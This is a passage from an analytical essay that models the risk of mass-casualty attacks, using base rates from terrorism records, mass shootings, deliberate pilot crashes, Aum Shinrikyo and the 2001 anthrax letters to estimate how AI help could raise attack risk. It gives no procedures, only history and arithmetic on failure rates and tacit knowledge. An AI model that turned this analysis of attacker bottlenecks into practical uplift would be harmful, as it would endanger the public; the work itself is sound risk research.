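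The repair also weakens a conclusion that Sotos draws from equal q, that the technology with the most potential users dominates the total risk. The argument about weak attackers is nearly the same, and it assumes that newcomers are about as dangerous as the people who could already act. Suppose AI raised the number able to act from 180,000 specialists to 18 million people. If the newcomers' average q were a tenth of the specialists', n would rise a hundredfold but the risk only elevenfold. If it were ten times the specialists', the risk would rise almost a thousandfold.

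At realistic levels of risk, how unevenly people share a given total risk has little effect on the chance of at least one attack. Uneven shares raise that chance because fewer attacks coincide. The effect is large when individual risks are high. Two people with a 50 percent chance each give a 75 percent chance of at least one attack, but if one is certain to attack and the other never will, an attack is certain. If 180,000 people each have a one in ten million chance of attacking in a year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1.78 percent. If a single person carried all of that risk, it would be 1.80 percent.

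Uncertainty about a q that everyone shares lowers the chance of an attack, which is the opposite effect and a much larger one. If a million people are able to attack and q is known to be one in a million, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 63 percent. If q is instead equally likely to be two in a million or zero, its average is unchanged, but the chance of an attack falls to 43 percent, halfway between 86 percent and zero. It falls because doubling q doubles the expected number of attacks, but many of the extra attacks come in years that would have had one anyway.

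Uncertainty about q can still lead people to underestimate the risk, because the comparison holds the average q fixed, and people who are unsure by several orders of magnitude seldom use the average. Suppose somebody accepts Sotos's 180,000 and thinks q is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a billion. The chance of disaster within 39 years is then about 25 percent. Using the average q in the formula gives 30 percent, which is a little too high. Using the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, one in a hundred million, gives 7 percent, which understates the risk by a factor of more than three.

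Survival is also evidence about the size of the risk. Sotos thought one in a million was probably too low an estimate of q, the yearly probability that a person who knows how to collapse civilization does so. But if q were one in a million and n, the number of such people, were 180,000, the chance of getting through the ten years from 2016 to 2025 without a disaster would have been about one in six. Surviving those years is evidence against that combination, though it doesn't refute it. It barely distinguishes a q of one in ten million (an 84 percent chance of survival) from one in a billion (99.8 percent). It is also evidence only about the product nq, so perhaps q is one in a million and far fewer than 180,000 people have the ability.

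### Teams, copycats and failures

The formula also assumes that people act independently. If Torres's 500 people could press their buttons only in fixed teams of five, and each team had a 1 percent chance of doing so, there would be 100 independent actors and the chance of doom would fall from 99 to 63 percent. A shared cause, such as a war or a new ideology, can raise q for many people in the same year. If the average number of attacks per year stays the same, attacks then cluster, so years with no attacks and years with several both become more likely.

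Imitation begins only after somebody has attacked, so it doesn't change the time until the first attack or Sotos's median. But in Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, where devastation takes hundreds of separate attacks, copycats could carry out most of them.

Sotos's q also combines the chance that someone tries with the chance that they succeed. If q means only the chance of trying, the yearly risk is n × q × P, where P is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the 39 years become 3,900. A hundredfold cut in q would do the same, so errors of the same proportion in q and P have the same effect.

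An attacker's probability of success, P, can be very small when an attack has many stages. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack as a chain of steps, and the attacker can fail at any of them. As an invented example, someone with an even chance at each of ten independent steps would complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If software removed five of the steps, they would succeed about once in 32. A tool that shortens the chain can therefore matter more than one that recruits more people to begin it. In the paper's model, weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls.

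A low P also means that failed attempts would probably give warning of a successful one. If each of 180,000 people had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of trying, and one attempt in a hundred succeeded, somebody would make an attempt about every 56 years, and on average 99 would fail before one succeeded. Governments would be very unlikely to watch dozens of attempts to end civilization and change nothing. Holm's objection that a major attack would provoke a crackdown applies to failures too, if somebody notices them. Attackers could also learn from the failures.

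The figure of 3,900 years expresses this year's risk. It makes little sense as a forecast, which depends much more on how the risk changes. If q is one in a billion but the number of people with the ability doubles every ten years, the median time falls from 3,900 years to about 81, by which time 48 million people would have the ability. If q is one in ten million, the higher value, but better defences halve the yearly risk every ten years, the chance that disaster ever happens is only 23 percent. Sotos expects n to grow rapidly. He also expects defence to lag behind attack, because a microbe can spread before anyone has a countermeasure and because it is harder to repair a body than to harm it.

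### Who counts as able

The figure of 180,000 is based on a count of publications, and Sotos admits that the "sophisticated knowledge" it stands for has no clear definition. It must include many people who have never worked with a dangerous virus, or who contributed only the statistics to five papers on genetics. It leaves out people who don't publish, such as technicians, company scientists and staff of secret military laboratories.

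Sotos also considers the possibility that money is the real constraint, and counts people and families rich enough to hire the scientists and buy the equipment. The choice changes the answer enormously:

| Who counts as able | n | Median time at q = one in a million | Median time at q = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of five or more papers | 180,000 | About 4 years | About 3,900 years |
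| Fortunes of at least $1 billion | 2,755 | About 250 years | About 250,000 years |
| Fortunes of at least $10 billion | 228 | About 3,000 years | About 3 million years |

Even these figures depend on the assumption that somebody can already make a pathogen that would end civilization. Sotos's evidence is that nobody in the dispute over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory argued that scientists in 2019 were incapable of making such a virus. That supports the claim that people can engineer a pandemic, but he also says that the Covid-19 virus is not an "end-times plague", and being able to make one does not show that anyone can make the other. If nobody can yet make a civilization-ending pathogen, n is zero and so is the current risk, however many people would like to make one.

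Most of the authors Sotos counts have years of training and access to a laboratory, so the count also leaves out low-resource actors. The dispute about AI is over how many of these actors AI will add. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a newer model, uses historical cases, expert judgement and comparable classes of events, which, unlike Sotos's count, concern attackers.

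### Halving the number of willing people

Bostrom is pessimistic about offsetting the growing number of people able to act by reducing the number who want to. He estimates that halving this second group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities, such as easy nukes, by only 5 or 10 percent. He explains the idea but doesn't show the arithmetic.

Let R be the number of people in the residual, and m the number it would take to devastate civilization with some new technology. Devastation follows if R is at least m. Nobody knows m in advance, so Bostrom assumes it is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude, such as 1 to 10, 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000. Halving R prevents the disaster only if m lies between R/2 and R. On a logarithmic scale, that range is always log10(2), or about 0.3, wide. If the possible values of m up to R cover three orders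 of magnitude, halving R averts 0.3/3, or 10 percent, of the disasters, and if they cover six, it averts 5 percent.

In his own example, Bostrom supposes that a technology lets an average person kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive, with each roughly equally likely. Killing 15 percent of humanity would then take about 1,200, 120, 12, two or one successful attackers, respectively. A residual of 8,000 people, or one in a million, is big enough in all five cases, and so is a residual of 4,000. Cutting the residual from 2,000 to 1,000 would bring it below the number needed in the first case only.

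This calculation assumes that everyone who is willing also acts and succeeds, so the only uncertainty is whether there are enough willing people. When few people are able to act and each is unlikely to try, the risk is close to nq, and halving the number of willing people halves it. In Torres's button example, going from 500 people to 250 cuts the chance of doom by only about 7 percent, from 99.3 percent to 91.9 percent, while going from ten people to five cuts it almost in half, from 9.6 percent to 4.9 percent.

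The present world looks more like the second situation. If the yearly risk of a civilization-ending attack were as high as 30 percent, the chance of going ten years without one would have been about 1 in 35. A programme that halved the number of willing people today would therefore be worth far more than Bostrom's 5 or 10 percent suggests, at least until a technology arrives that almost anybody can use. He partly agrees, since he thinks screening laboratory staff could help while only specialists can carry out an attack. His estimate also leaves out indirect effects, though he notes in a footnote that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become cooperative enough to support stronger governance.

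Ćirković argues for shrinking the residual directly. He blames totalitarianism for much of it, so he proposes resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising people they have already damaged. He suspects that people who turned against humanity after suffering under such a regime may be easier to win back, because their opposition to the regime reflects some remaining moral sense. This is a guess, which he implicitly acknowledges by calling for further research.

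His better argument is that even with a Type-1 technology, an attack probably takes some minimum number of people who can coordinate. If it takes five, halving the number of willing people reduces the number of possible five-person teams by a factor of about 32. The real benefit would be smaller, since people with the same obsession look for each other, but the risk could still easily fall by more than half. Where one person is enough, halving the number of willing people still doubles the median time to disaster in Sotos's model, from 39 years to 77 in the more alarming case.

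It is unclear how much of the residual this policy could reach. In the novel from which Ćirković takes his main example, the scientist's chief collaborator is an American billionaire radicalised by deep ecology.

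## How many people want to kill on a mass scale

Nobody has counted the people who would destroy civilization if they could. Surveys and attack records cover much larger groups. People arguing about misuse often conflate four groups, each much smaller than the one before: people who have violent thoughts, people who attack someone, people who want to kill as many others as possible, and people who want everyone dead.

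The share of people willing to do something also differs from q, the yearly chance that a person tries it. Suppose one person in a million would like to destroy a city, and such people, given the means, would act after 20 years on average. Then q for a randomly chosen person is about one in 20 million. Bostrom's figure of more than one in a million is a guess about the share, so using it as q overstates the risk unless willing people act within about a year.

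### From thoughts to attacks

In a 2025 University of Michigan survey of about 7,000 American adults, published in JAMA Network Open in 2026, about 7 percent said they had at some point seriously thought about shooting another person. That corresponds to 19.4 million people, according to the university's own account by Gavin, *Thoughts don’t kill people*. About 8.7 million had thought about it in the past year. Most had a particular person in mind. Half said it was an enemy, and a quarter said it was someone they didn't know, which could mean a stranger they had quarrelled with or people in a public place.

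Far fewer had taken a step towards doing it. Gizmodo's *Here’s How Many Americans Have Ever Thought About Shooting Someone Else* reports that 1.6 percent had thought of getting a gun to shoot someone, and 0.6 percent had taken a gun to a specific place intending to do so. Brian Hicks, the psychologist who led the study, told Gavin that the small proportion who act cause tens of thousands of gun deaths and injuries a year. That is one victim for every 100 to 400 people who thought about shooting someone that year. The comparison is rough, because one shooter can hit several people and some shooters never thought about it beforehand.

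Surveys cannot measure wishes much rarer than these. The 0.6 percent who took a gun somewhere are about 42 respondents, so a few who were joking or ticked the wrong box would change the figure noticeably. If one adult in a million wanted to kill as many people as possible, a sample of 7,000 would have less than a 1 percent chance of including one. Anyone in the sample who claimed to want this would more likely have made a mistake than meant it.

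Evidence about rarer behaviour has to come from attacks. The Global Terrorism Database, compiled at the University of Maryland mainly from news reports, lists an average of about one attack a year per 700,000 people worldwide between 2010 and 2019. In the European Union, Britain, North America, Australia and a few other Western countries, the rate was about one per 3 million. These are *base rates*, meaning how often an event happened in a defined population over a defined period. They count attacks rather than attackers, so a small insurgent cell that plants 20 bombs adds 20, while a plot by ten people adds one. They also include attacks that killed nobody, which were the majority.

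The rates also vary between groups. Self-described Northern Irish nationalists carried out about 60 attacks a year per million people, more than 600 times the rate for American environmentalists, who carried out fewer than 0.1. The group sizes come from surveys of uneven quality, but no plausible error would remove a gap that large. A value of q measured in one place and decade may therefore be badly wrong for another.

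Public mass shootings are better evidence about people who want many deaths. Between 1966 and 2023, about 200 people in the United States carried out a public shooting that killed at least four victims. With an average population of about 260 million, that is one attacker per 75 million people per year. The rate has risen, but even eight attackers a year among today's 265 million adults would be one in 33 million. Lack of access to guns explains little of this rarity, since about a third of American adults own one. If all eight attackers were gun owners, the rate among owners would still be one in 11 million.

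Only about a quarter of these shooters had shown an interest in extremist ideas, so a terrorism database misses most of them. The terrorism rate may therefore undercount the people who want to kill strangers.

| Thought or act | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Seriously thinking of shooting someone (US) | 1 in 30 adults |
| Death or injury from a gun fired by someone else (US) | 1 per 3,000 to 13,000 adults |
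| Terrorist attack (worldwide) | 1 per 700,000 people |
| Terrorist attack (Western countries) | 1 per 3 million people |
| Public mass shooting with at least four deaths (US) | 1 per 75 million people |

The rate falls by a factor of about 2.5 million from the top of the table to the bottom, so counting everyone with violent thoughts as a potential mass murderer would overestimate the number by roughly that much. But the bottom row does not show how many shooters would have used a far deadlier weapon if they had owned one. Some wanted to kill particular classmates or colleagues, and a pandemic would not have served that aim.

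### Who would press the button

Torres also asks who would deliberately press a doomsday button if every person on Earth had one. That person would have to want both to die and to kill everyone else. Most governments and terrorist groups want neither. Torres points out that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group they want to survive.

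Torres thinks the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed a button that killed everyone. They had planned to kill hundreds of people and then themselves, and one had written in his diary about killing mankind. That makes them more likely to have pressed it than almost any political terrorist. Still, Torres is guessing what two teenagers with a grudge against their school would have done to everyone else.

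The test also makes killing everyone effortless. A person could press a button in one bad minute, but a real attack might take months of work, during which the mood could pass. Probably far more people would therefore press the button than would work towards the same result. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola said that he would gladly sacrifice himself by pressing a button if it meant millions of people would die. He lived to 87 and is not known to have attacked anybody.

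Linkola also wished for millions of deaths, not extinction. In the later *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. People with any of the first three might refuse to press the button but still want to release a pathogen. Torres's example is Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who wanted civilization to collapse but did not want humanity to die out. Someone like him would probably prefer a pathogen or a nuclear weapon to self-replicating machines that might consume the whole biosphere.

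The button test is therefore too strict for AI misuse. It identifies the attackers who matter most for predicting extinction, but people who would be satisfied with a million deaths could account for most of the expected harm without passing it.

### Ideologies that could motivate omnicide

The terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people will decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. They have in mind people with severe depression, delusions or strange private beliefs. Like Bostrom, they reason from the size of the population, not from a count of such people. A handful out of 8 billion is roughly one in a billion, about a thousandth of Bostrom's figure, but the two guesses are compatible because "at least" a handful could mean many more.

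Groups need a motive that their members can share, and Kallenborn and Ackerman find three ideologies that could plausibly supply one. They call the first *cathartic utopianism*, the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can follow. Most believers wait for God or some other outside force to destroy it, and only those who think they must do it themselves are dangerous. Many also expect a chosen few to survive. Kallenborn and Ackerman's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, but later interviews with members suggest that they expected to survive a nuclear war started by others and then help to rebuild. People who expect survivors might welcome an enormous death toll, but they would not press Torres's button.

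*Extreme environmentalism* holds that humanity, or at least civilization, must end so that other species can flourish. In 1989 a contributor to the *Earth First! Journal* asked for research on a virus that would eliminate humans and spare every other species. A group called RISE wanted to kill everyone except a small number of enlightened revolutionaries, who would repopulate the planet.

The third ideology is *strong negative utilitarianism*, a moral theory on which reducing suffering matters far more than increasing happiness. It could imply that killing everyone painlessly is right, because nobody would be left to suffer. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection in 1958, and Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had adopted the theory. In 2025 a man with related beliefs bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He used conventional explosives and killed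 only himself, but the case shows that a philosophical objection to human life can lead to violence.

These ideologies show that a person could want everyone dead for reasons that make sense to them, but they give almost no evidence of how many people do. Most of the examples in the first two ideologies involve people who hoped for survivors, which suggests that far fewer people want no survivors than the apocalyptic language of similar groups would imply.

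### If AI replaces the group

Kallenborn and Ackerman call it a "silver lining" that an individual would currently find it much harder than a group to cause harm on this scale. In most cases, several people would have to want such harm, and a lone misanthrope with a private theory has nobody to recruit. People join ordinary terrorist groups because of relatives, romantic partners or a taste for excitement, but few of these reasons would lead someone to accept the death of everyone, including those relatives and partners.

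AI could weaken this protection by doing work for which a lone attacker would otherwise need colleagues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8,000 people in the world want to kill everyone, and that 80 of them have found each other and formed 16 groups of five. If an attack takes five people, there are 16 potential attackers. If AI lets one person do it, there are 8,000, which is 500 times as many, even though no more people want to kill. The added attackers would include those who are hardest for the police to find through an organisation or its literature.

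The increase in attempts would probably be smaller. A group provides encouragement and discipline as well as labour, and people who struggle to maintain friendships may also struggle to follow a plan for a year. The need for accomplices also offers less protection than it seems to, because a leader can give members separate tasks and lie about their purpose. If an attack now takes one committed person and four deceived assistants, replacing the assistants with software would remove little of that protection.

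Working alone also doesn't guarantee secrecy. In the Michigan survey, 21 percent of the people who had thought of shooting someone had told another person. That gives friends and relatives a chance to intervene, though a large majority had told nobody.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm, meaning extinction or a global collapse, in the near to medium term. Their main reason is that terrorists lack the capability. If AI supplied the capability and also removed the need for a group, it would weaken both of the obstacles they describe.

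### Airline pilots

An airline pilot can already kill more than a hundred people without buying a weapon, recruiting anyone or learning a new skill. Pilots are therefore evidence about what people do when they have the ability to kill many people. *Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2023) counts six airline crashes that pilots caused deliberately, from a Japan Airlines flight in 1982 to a Germanwings flight in 2015. Each crash killed between 24 and 217 people.

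Governments have disputed two of the six. Indonesian investigators left the cause of the 1997 SilkAir crash undetermined, and Egypt blamed a mechanical fault for the 1999 EgyptAir crash. Three later disasters may also belong on the list: Malaysia Airlines 370 in 2014, China Eastern 5735 in 2022 and Air India 171 in 2025. In the Air India case, both fuel control switches moved to the cut-off position seconds after take-off. Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) reports that by July 2026 investigators had found no defect in the switches' locking mechanism but had not yet published their final report. The lack of a defect is consistent with either a deliberate act or a mistake.

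According to investigators, a co-pilot also tried to crash a flydubai plane carrying more than 170 people, most of them Israeli, on 30 September 2026 (Reuters, *Explainer-What do we know about flydubai flight 1073?*, 2026). The plane landed safely in Saudi Arabia.

Calculating a yearly rate also requires the number of pilots, which can be estimated from the number of flights. Jenkins and Butterworth put the total at more than a billion flights in 40 years, or about 25 million a year. If each flight has two pilots and each pilot flies 250 times a year, that takes 200,000 pilots. They would have worked about 9 million pilot-years from 1982 to 2026. The 250 is an assumption. Short-haul pilots fly more often and long-haul pilots much less, so the total could be off by a factor of two.

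| Cases counted | Number | Yearly rate per pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that no government has disputed | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All those counted by Jenkins and Butterworth | 6 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Also Malaysia 370, China Eastern and Air India | 9 | 1 in 1 million |
| Also the alleged flydubai attempt | 10 | 1 in 900,000 |

The disputes matter little, because accepting all of them changes the rate by only a factor of 2.5. Chance matters about as much, since with only six cases the underlying rate could easily be half or twice the observed one. A fair estimate of the rate is about one in a million.

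Airlines and regulators, however, screen pilots' health, and the job requires years of steady training. These requirements should exclude many people who are violent or severely disturbed. Pilots also seldom sit alone at the controls. In four of the six crashes, the pilot is known or suspected to have waited until the other pilot left the cockpit. These safeguards presumably lower the rate, so it might be higher among an unscreened public with the same power.

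Screening does not remove everyone who is suicidal. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a review of depression among airline pilots, cites a survey in which 4.1 percent had thoughts of being better off dead or of harming themselves within the past two weeks. Among 200,000 pilots, that would be about 8,200 at any time. Yet the six accepted or disputed crashes average only one every seven or eight years, or roughly one a year for every 60,000 pilots with such thoughts. The drop from thoughts to acts is much steeper than in the survey about shooting, partly because these pilots were thinking about their own deaths and not about killing anyone else.

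Most of these pilots, however, seem to have wanted to die and to have used a plane because it was at hand. They may have accepted the passengers' deaths rather than sought them. Suicidal pilots of small aircraft commonly want to die alone. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* found nine suicides in US accident records and reports only one dead passenger among them. A pathogen that takes months to prepare would be a poor method of suicide, so it would probably not appeal to most people like these.

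A pilot who wanted to kill as many people as possible could aim at a crowded building. None of the six did, though the alleged flydubai attempt may be an exception. According to Pavithran (2026), in *flydubai incident*, investigators in the United Arab Emirates suspect the co-pilot of planning to target Ben Gurion Airport in Israel. If they are right, there has been one such attempt in about 9 million pilot-years. Otherwise there have been none, which would be hard to reconcile with a rate above one in 3 million. The pilots' record therefore suggests that q is several times lower than one in a million for people who want to maximise deaths.

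### Drivers

Cars and trucks are a useful check because hundreds of millions of people have them and hardly anybody screens the drivers. Between 2016 and 2025, at least six vehicle attacks in Europe and North America killed ten or more people each, in Nice, Berlin, Barcelona, Toronto, New Orleans and Vancouver. The two regions have very roughly 500 million drivers, so that is about one attack per 800 million drivers per year.

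That figure counts only attacks that killed many people, while q is the chance that a person tries to. If 20 drivers tried to kill a crowd for each one who killed ten people, the rate of attempts would be about one in 40 million. The ratio of 20 to one is illustrative, because police records often don't show how many deaths a driver wanted.

Suicide distorts this comparison much less. A driver who only wants to die can hit a wall, so one who steers into a crowd almost certainly wants to kill. But the rate for any single weapon underestimates how many people want to kill by any means. Some would-be killers choose a gun or a bomb, and others may do nothing because they doubt a car would kill enough people, though a more powerful weapon might attract them.

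### A range for q

For a person who has the means, the yearly chance of attempting an attack meant to kill at least dozens of people is probably between one in a million and one in 100 million. The upper end comes from deliberate crashes by pilots, and it is likely too high because the motive for most of those crashes was suicide. Data on American mass shooters and drivers who attack crowds suggest a chance of around one in 10 million to one in 100 million, including failed attempts. Only a minority of either group would have wanted to kill thousands, so the chance of attempting an attack on that scale could be lower still.

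These values are far below the one in 10,000 in the invented example that introduced the formula, where a million amateurs with AI help made 100 attempts a year and caused 1,000 expected deaths a year. If q were one in a million, the same people would make one attempt a year and cause ten expected deaths a year. If it were one in a hundred million, they would make one attempt a century and cause a tenth of an expected death a year. Expected deaths from experts would also fall if their q were equally low, so this correction lowers total expected deaths but doesn't show which group would cause more of them.

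The data hardly constrain q for people who want everyone dead. Even if ten serious omnicidal projects had begun in the past 50 years, the rate would be only about one per 30 billion person-years. Nearly everyone alive in that period knew they had no realistic way to kill everyone, so this rate is closer to a lower bound than an estimate. It could be hundreds of times higher among people who had the means.

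The range would stay wide even with better records, because q depends on the weapon and the effort it takes as well as on the person. Impulsive attackers who would use a gun the same afternoon would not spend a year preparing an attack. People with a grudge against one town would not choose a method that could kill millions, but it may attract others who thought smaller attacks pointless.

Imitation could also raise q after a first success. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* compared US suicides by private pilots before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It found that a fatal crash was 3.68 times as likely to be a suicide in the year after the attacks as before them, and that the risk had almost returned to normal by the third year. The increase is based on only four deaths in the first year, so its size is very uncertain. After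 the Germanwings crash, 3 of 454 fatal US accidents were suicides, compared with 6 of 1,292 in the five years before. The earlier rate would have produced about two, so the difference is about one suicide.

If each attack inspires r further attacks on average, and each of those inspires r more, one original attack leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. With r at one half, imitation doubles the number of attacks. With r at 0.9, it multiplies the number by ten. If r reached 1 or more, attacks would keep multiplying until the police, new defences or a loss of interest stopped them.

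The truck attack in Nice in July 2016 was followed by several other vehicle attacks in European cities within 13 months. The timing suggests imitation, though many of the later attackers may have been responding to the same propaganda, since Islamic State had been urging its followers to use vehicles since 2014. The first successful attack with a new weapon would also prove that the method works, and records of attacks with familiar weapons cannot show how many people are waiting for that proof.

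## What lone attackers and small groups have achieved

People who set out to kill many people usually kill few or none. Nearly all the exceptions used familiar means, such as guns, vehicles, fire and explosives, and organisations carried out the largest attacks. This record is the main evidence about P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h, the harm a successful attempt does.

### The deadliest attacks

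Apart from plane crashes caused by pilots, the deadliest recent attack by one person was probably the subway fire in Daegu, South Korea. In February 2003 a suicidal man set fire to a train there, and 192 people died. Most of them were on a second train, which pulled in beside the burning one and did not leave.

| Attack | Attackers | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Daegu subway fire, 2003 | One man | 192 |
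| Truck attack in Nice, 2016 | One man | 86 |
| Bombing and shooting in Norway, 2011 | One man | 77 |
| Las Vegas shooting, 2017 | One man | 60 |
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | Two main conspirators | 168 |
| Cinema Rex fire, Iran, 1978 | A few arsonists | More than 400 |
| Truck bombs in Sinjar, Iraq, 2007 | An insurgent organisation | About 500 |
| Attack on Israel, 7 October 2023 | Hamas and allied groups | About 1,200 |
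| 11 September 2001 | Al-Qaeda | 2,977 |

The attacks of 11 September killed about 15 times as many people as the Daegu fire. But the 19 hijackers killed about 157 people each, no more than the Daegu arsonist, and that average leaves out everyone who planned and paid for the attacks. The several thousand fighters Hamas sent into Israel killed less than one person each on average. Organisations cause the highest death tolls mainly by coordinating many people, and a lone attacker in a crowded place can be as deadly as a hijacker.

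Researchers at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, counted 176 occasions between 1970 and 2014 when terrorists killed more than 100 people in one country on one day, HSToday reported. That is about four a year, and organisations were responsible for nearly all of them.

American public shootings with at least four deaths killed 1,364 people between 1966 and May 2023, according to *Epidemiology of Mass Shootings in the United States* (Peterson, Densley and colleagues, 2024). The average was about seven deaths per shooting, and the total is less than half the death toll of the 11 September attacks.

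### Typical attacks

Only 72 terrorist attacks in 2016, or half a percent of the total, killed 50 or more people, according to The World (2017). Two of them took place in the West, one in Nice and the other at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, and a lone man carried out each.

HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism* covers 923 attacks between 2010 and 2024 by people who had a terrorist ideology but took no orders from an organisation. Only 28 percent of the attacks killed anyone, and the average death toll was about one. Knives were the most common weapon. Half of the attacks were in Israel and the Palestinian territories, so the average may not hold elsewhere.

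The sociologist Ramón Spaaij compared lone attackers with terrorists in general in 15 countries between 1968 and 2010. Lone attackers killed 0.62 people per attack, while the average for all terrorist attacks was 1.6, according to War on the Rocks. Lone attackers carried out 1.8 percent of the attacks, so they caused about 0.7 percent of the deaths. For them to cause half the deaths, their death toll would have to rise about 140-fold relative to everyone else's. Low-resource actors as a whole caused more than 0.7 percent of the deaths, because that figure leaves out small groups with little money.

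In *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, Phillips (2015) combined Spaaij's cases with data on attacks by terrorist groups and found that groups were generally more lethal. The average group attack killed almost one person and the average lone attack about half as many. The finding does not independently confirm Spaaij's result, because both studies use the same lone-attacker cases.

The United States was an exception, with lone attackers usually deadlier than groups, despite 11 September. Phillips argues that this is because American police and intelligence agencies are unusually good at monitoring communications, which groups need but loners don't. American loners also kill more people than loners elsewhere. In Good Authority's *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly* (2016), Phillips suggests that imitation, culture or easier access to high-capacity weapons may be why. If Phillips is right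 about policing, AI that replaces accomplices would help attackers most in countries that are good at catching groups.

Some terrorists do not try to kill anybody, which complicates these comparisons, so Turner, Chermak and Freilich looked only at 230 American extremist attacks in which somebody died. For each death caused by a lone attacker, members of groups caused about 0.6, though most of the differences in deaths were marginal. The gap was clearer when they included injuries. Because their method also excludes attackers who tried to kill and failed, it shows that American loners who succeed in killing do at least as much harm as groups, but not how often they succeed.

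### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a non-state group trying to make biological weapons, and it was well resourced. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties and offices in three other countries, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

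Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's attacks, drawing on interviews with members, some of them on death row, that Danzig, Sageman and colleagues conducted for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). From 1990 the cult repeatedly tried to poison or infect people in and around Tokyo, first with a toxin and later with anthrax, but these attempts apparently harmed nobody. One member reportedly fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness afterwards.

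The police could have stopped the programme early. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building, and officers collected samples. Nobody tested them until after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway two years later.

Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. Even if it had, it would probably have failed at several later stages. Its programme therefore resembles the chain of steps in Sandberg and Nelson's model.

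The cult had more success with chemistry. In 1994 it killed eight people in Matsumoto with the nerve agent sarin. In March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, injuring thousands and killing thirteen people; a fourteenth victim died in 2020. The man who attacked Nice killed about four times as many people with a rented truck as the cult did in both attacks. However, the cult rushed the Tokyo attack because it expected a police raid, so the toll is a poor guide to the worst it could have done. Bleek also warns that Aum's biological efforts failed as much because of its bungling as because the task was difficult, and that a later group might be more competent.

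### The anthrax letters and RISE

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked with anthrax for decades at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

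*Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (jefftk, 2023) points out that the 2001 anthrax letters were the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group. If the FBI was right about who sent them, the attacker had expertise and laboratory access that no low-resource actor has. But the death toll may reflect his aims more than his ability. The letters either mentioned anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin, and someone trying to kill as many people as possible would be unlikely to include such warnings.

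RISE, the group that wanted to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the planet, came closer to being a low-resource actor. Its leaders were two students in Chicago, aged 18 and 19. One had worked in a hospital laboratory and managed to grow bacteria. They scaled their plan down from the whole world to the region around Chicago. Police arrested them in January 1972 because their recruits had informed on them. Nobody found out whether the plan would have worked, but two teenagers with a few cultures were very far from being able to exterminate humanity.

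### How far plotters get

START also keeps a public list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots by non-state actors. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) summarises its 593 events from 1990 to 2024. In 284 of them, or 48 percent, somebody used the weapon or tried to. In the rest, the plotters gave up or the authorities stopped them. At least 65 of the 284 attacks killed someone, and the known deaths from these weapons total 546, about 16 a year worldwide.

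Formal organisations were responsible for 64 percent of the events, individuals for 14 percent and independent cells of two to nine people for 8 percent. At least 43 percent of the attacks took place during an insurgency, when the attackers often had territory and money. Only 28 attacks or attempts involved biological agents, and all of those since 2011 used toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. Binder found that the actors generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills. Sophisticated biological work was extremely uncommon and occurred only in criminal cases involving insiders.

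The figure of 48 percent probably overstates how often plotters get as far as an attempt, because a person who reads about poisons for a month and then loses interest will not appear on any list. Death totals also vary with the definition. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, used an earlier version of START's list and counted 980 deaths, apparently including people killed by other weapons in the same attacks. They attribute just 19 of these deaths to biological agents. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* gives only 44 deaths in 353 chemical attacks, including seven in the Tokyo subway attack, for which the usual figure is thirteen. Even the highest total, which covers 31 years, is a third of the death toll of 11 September.

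### Why attacks fail or never happen

Missing tacit knowledge explains much of the difference between Aum's biological and chemical results. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's chief biologist had studied viruses and had no practical experience with bacteria. An AI system can explain a procedure and suggest why it went wrong, which should replace part of what a beginner would learn from a supervisor. The beginner still has to practise, at least until machines do the laboratory work, and will not ask the AI system for help with a failed experiment without noticing that it has failed.

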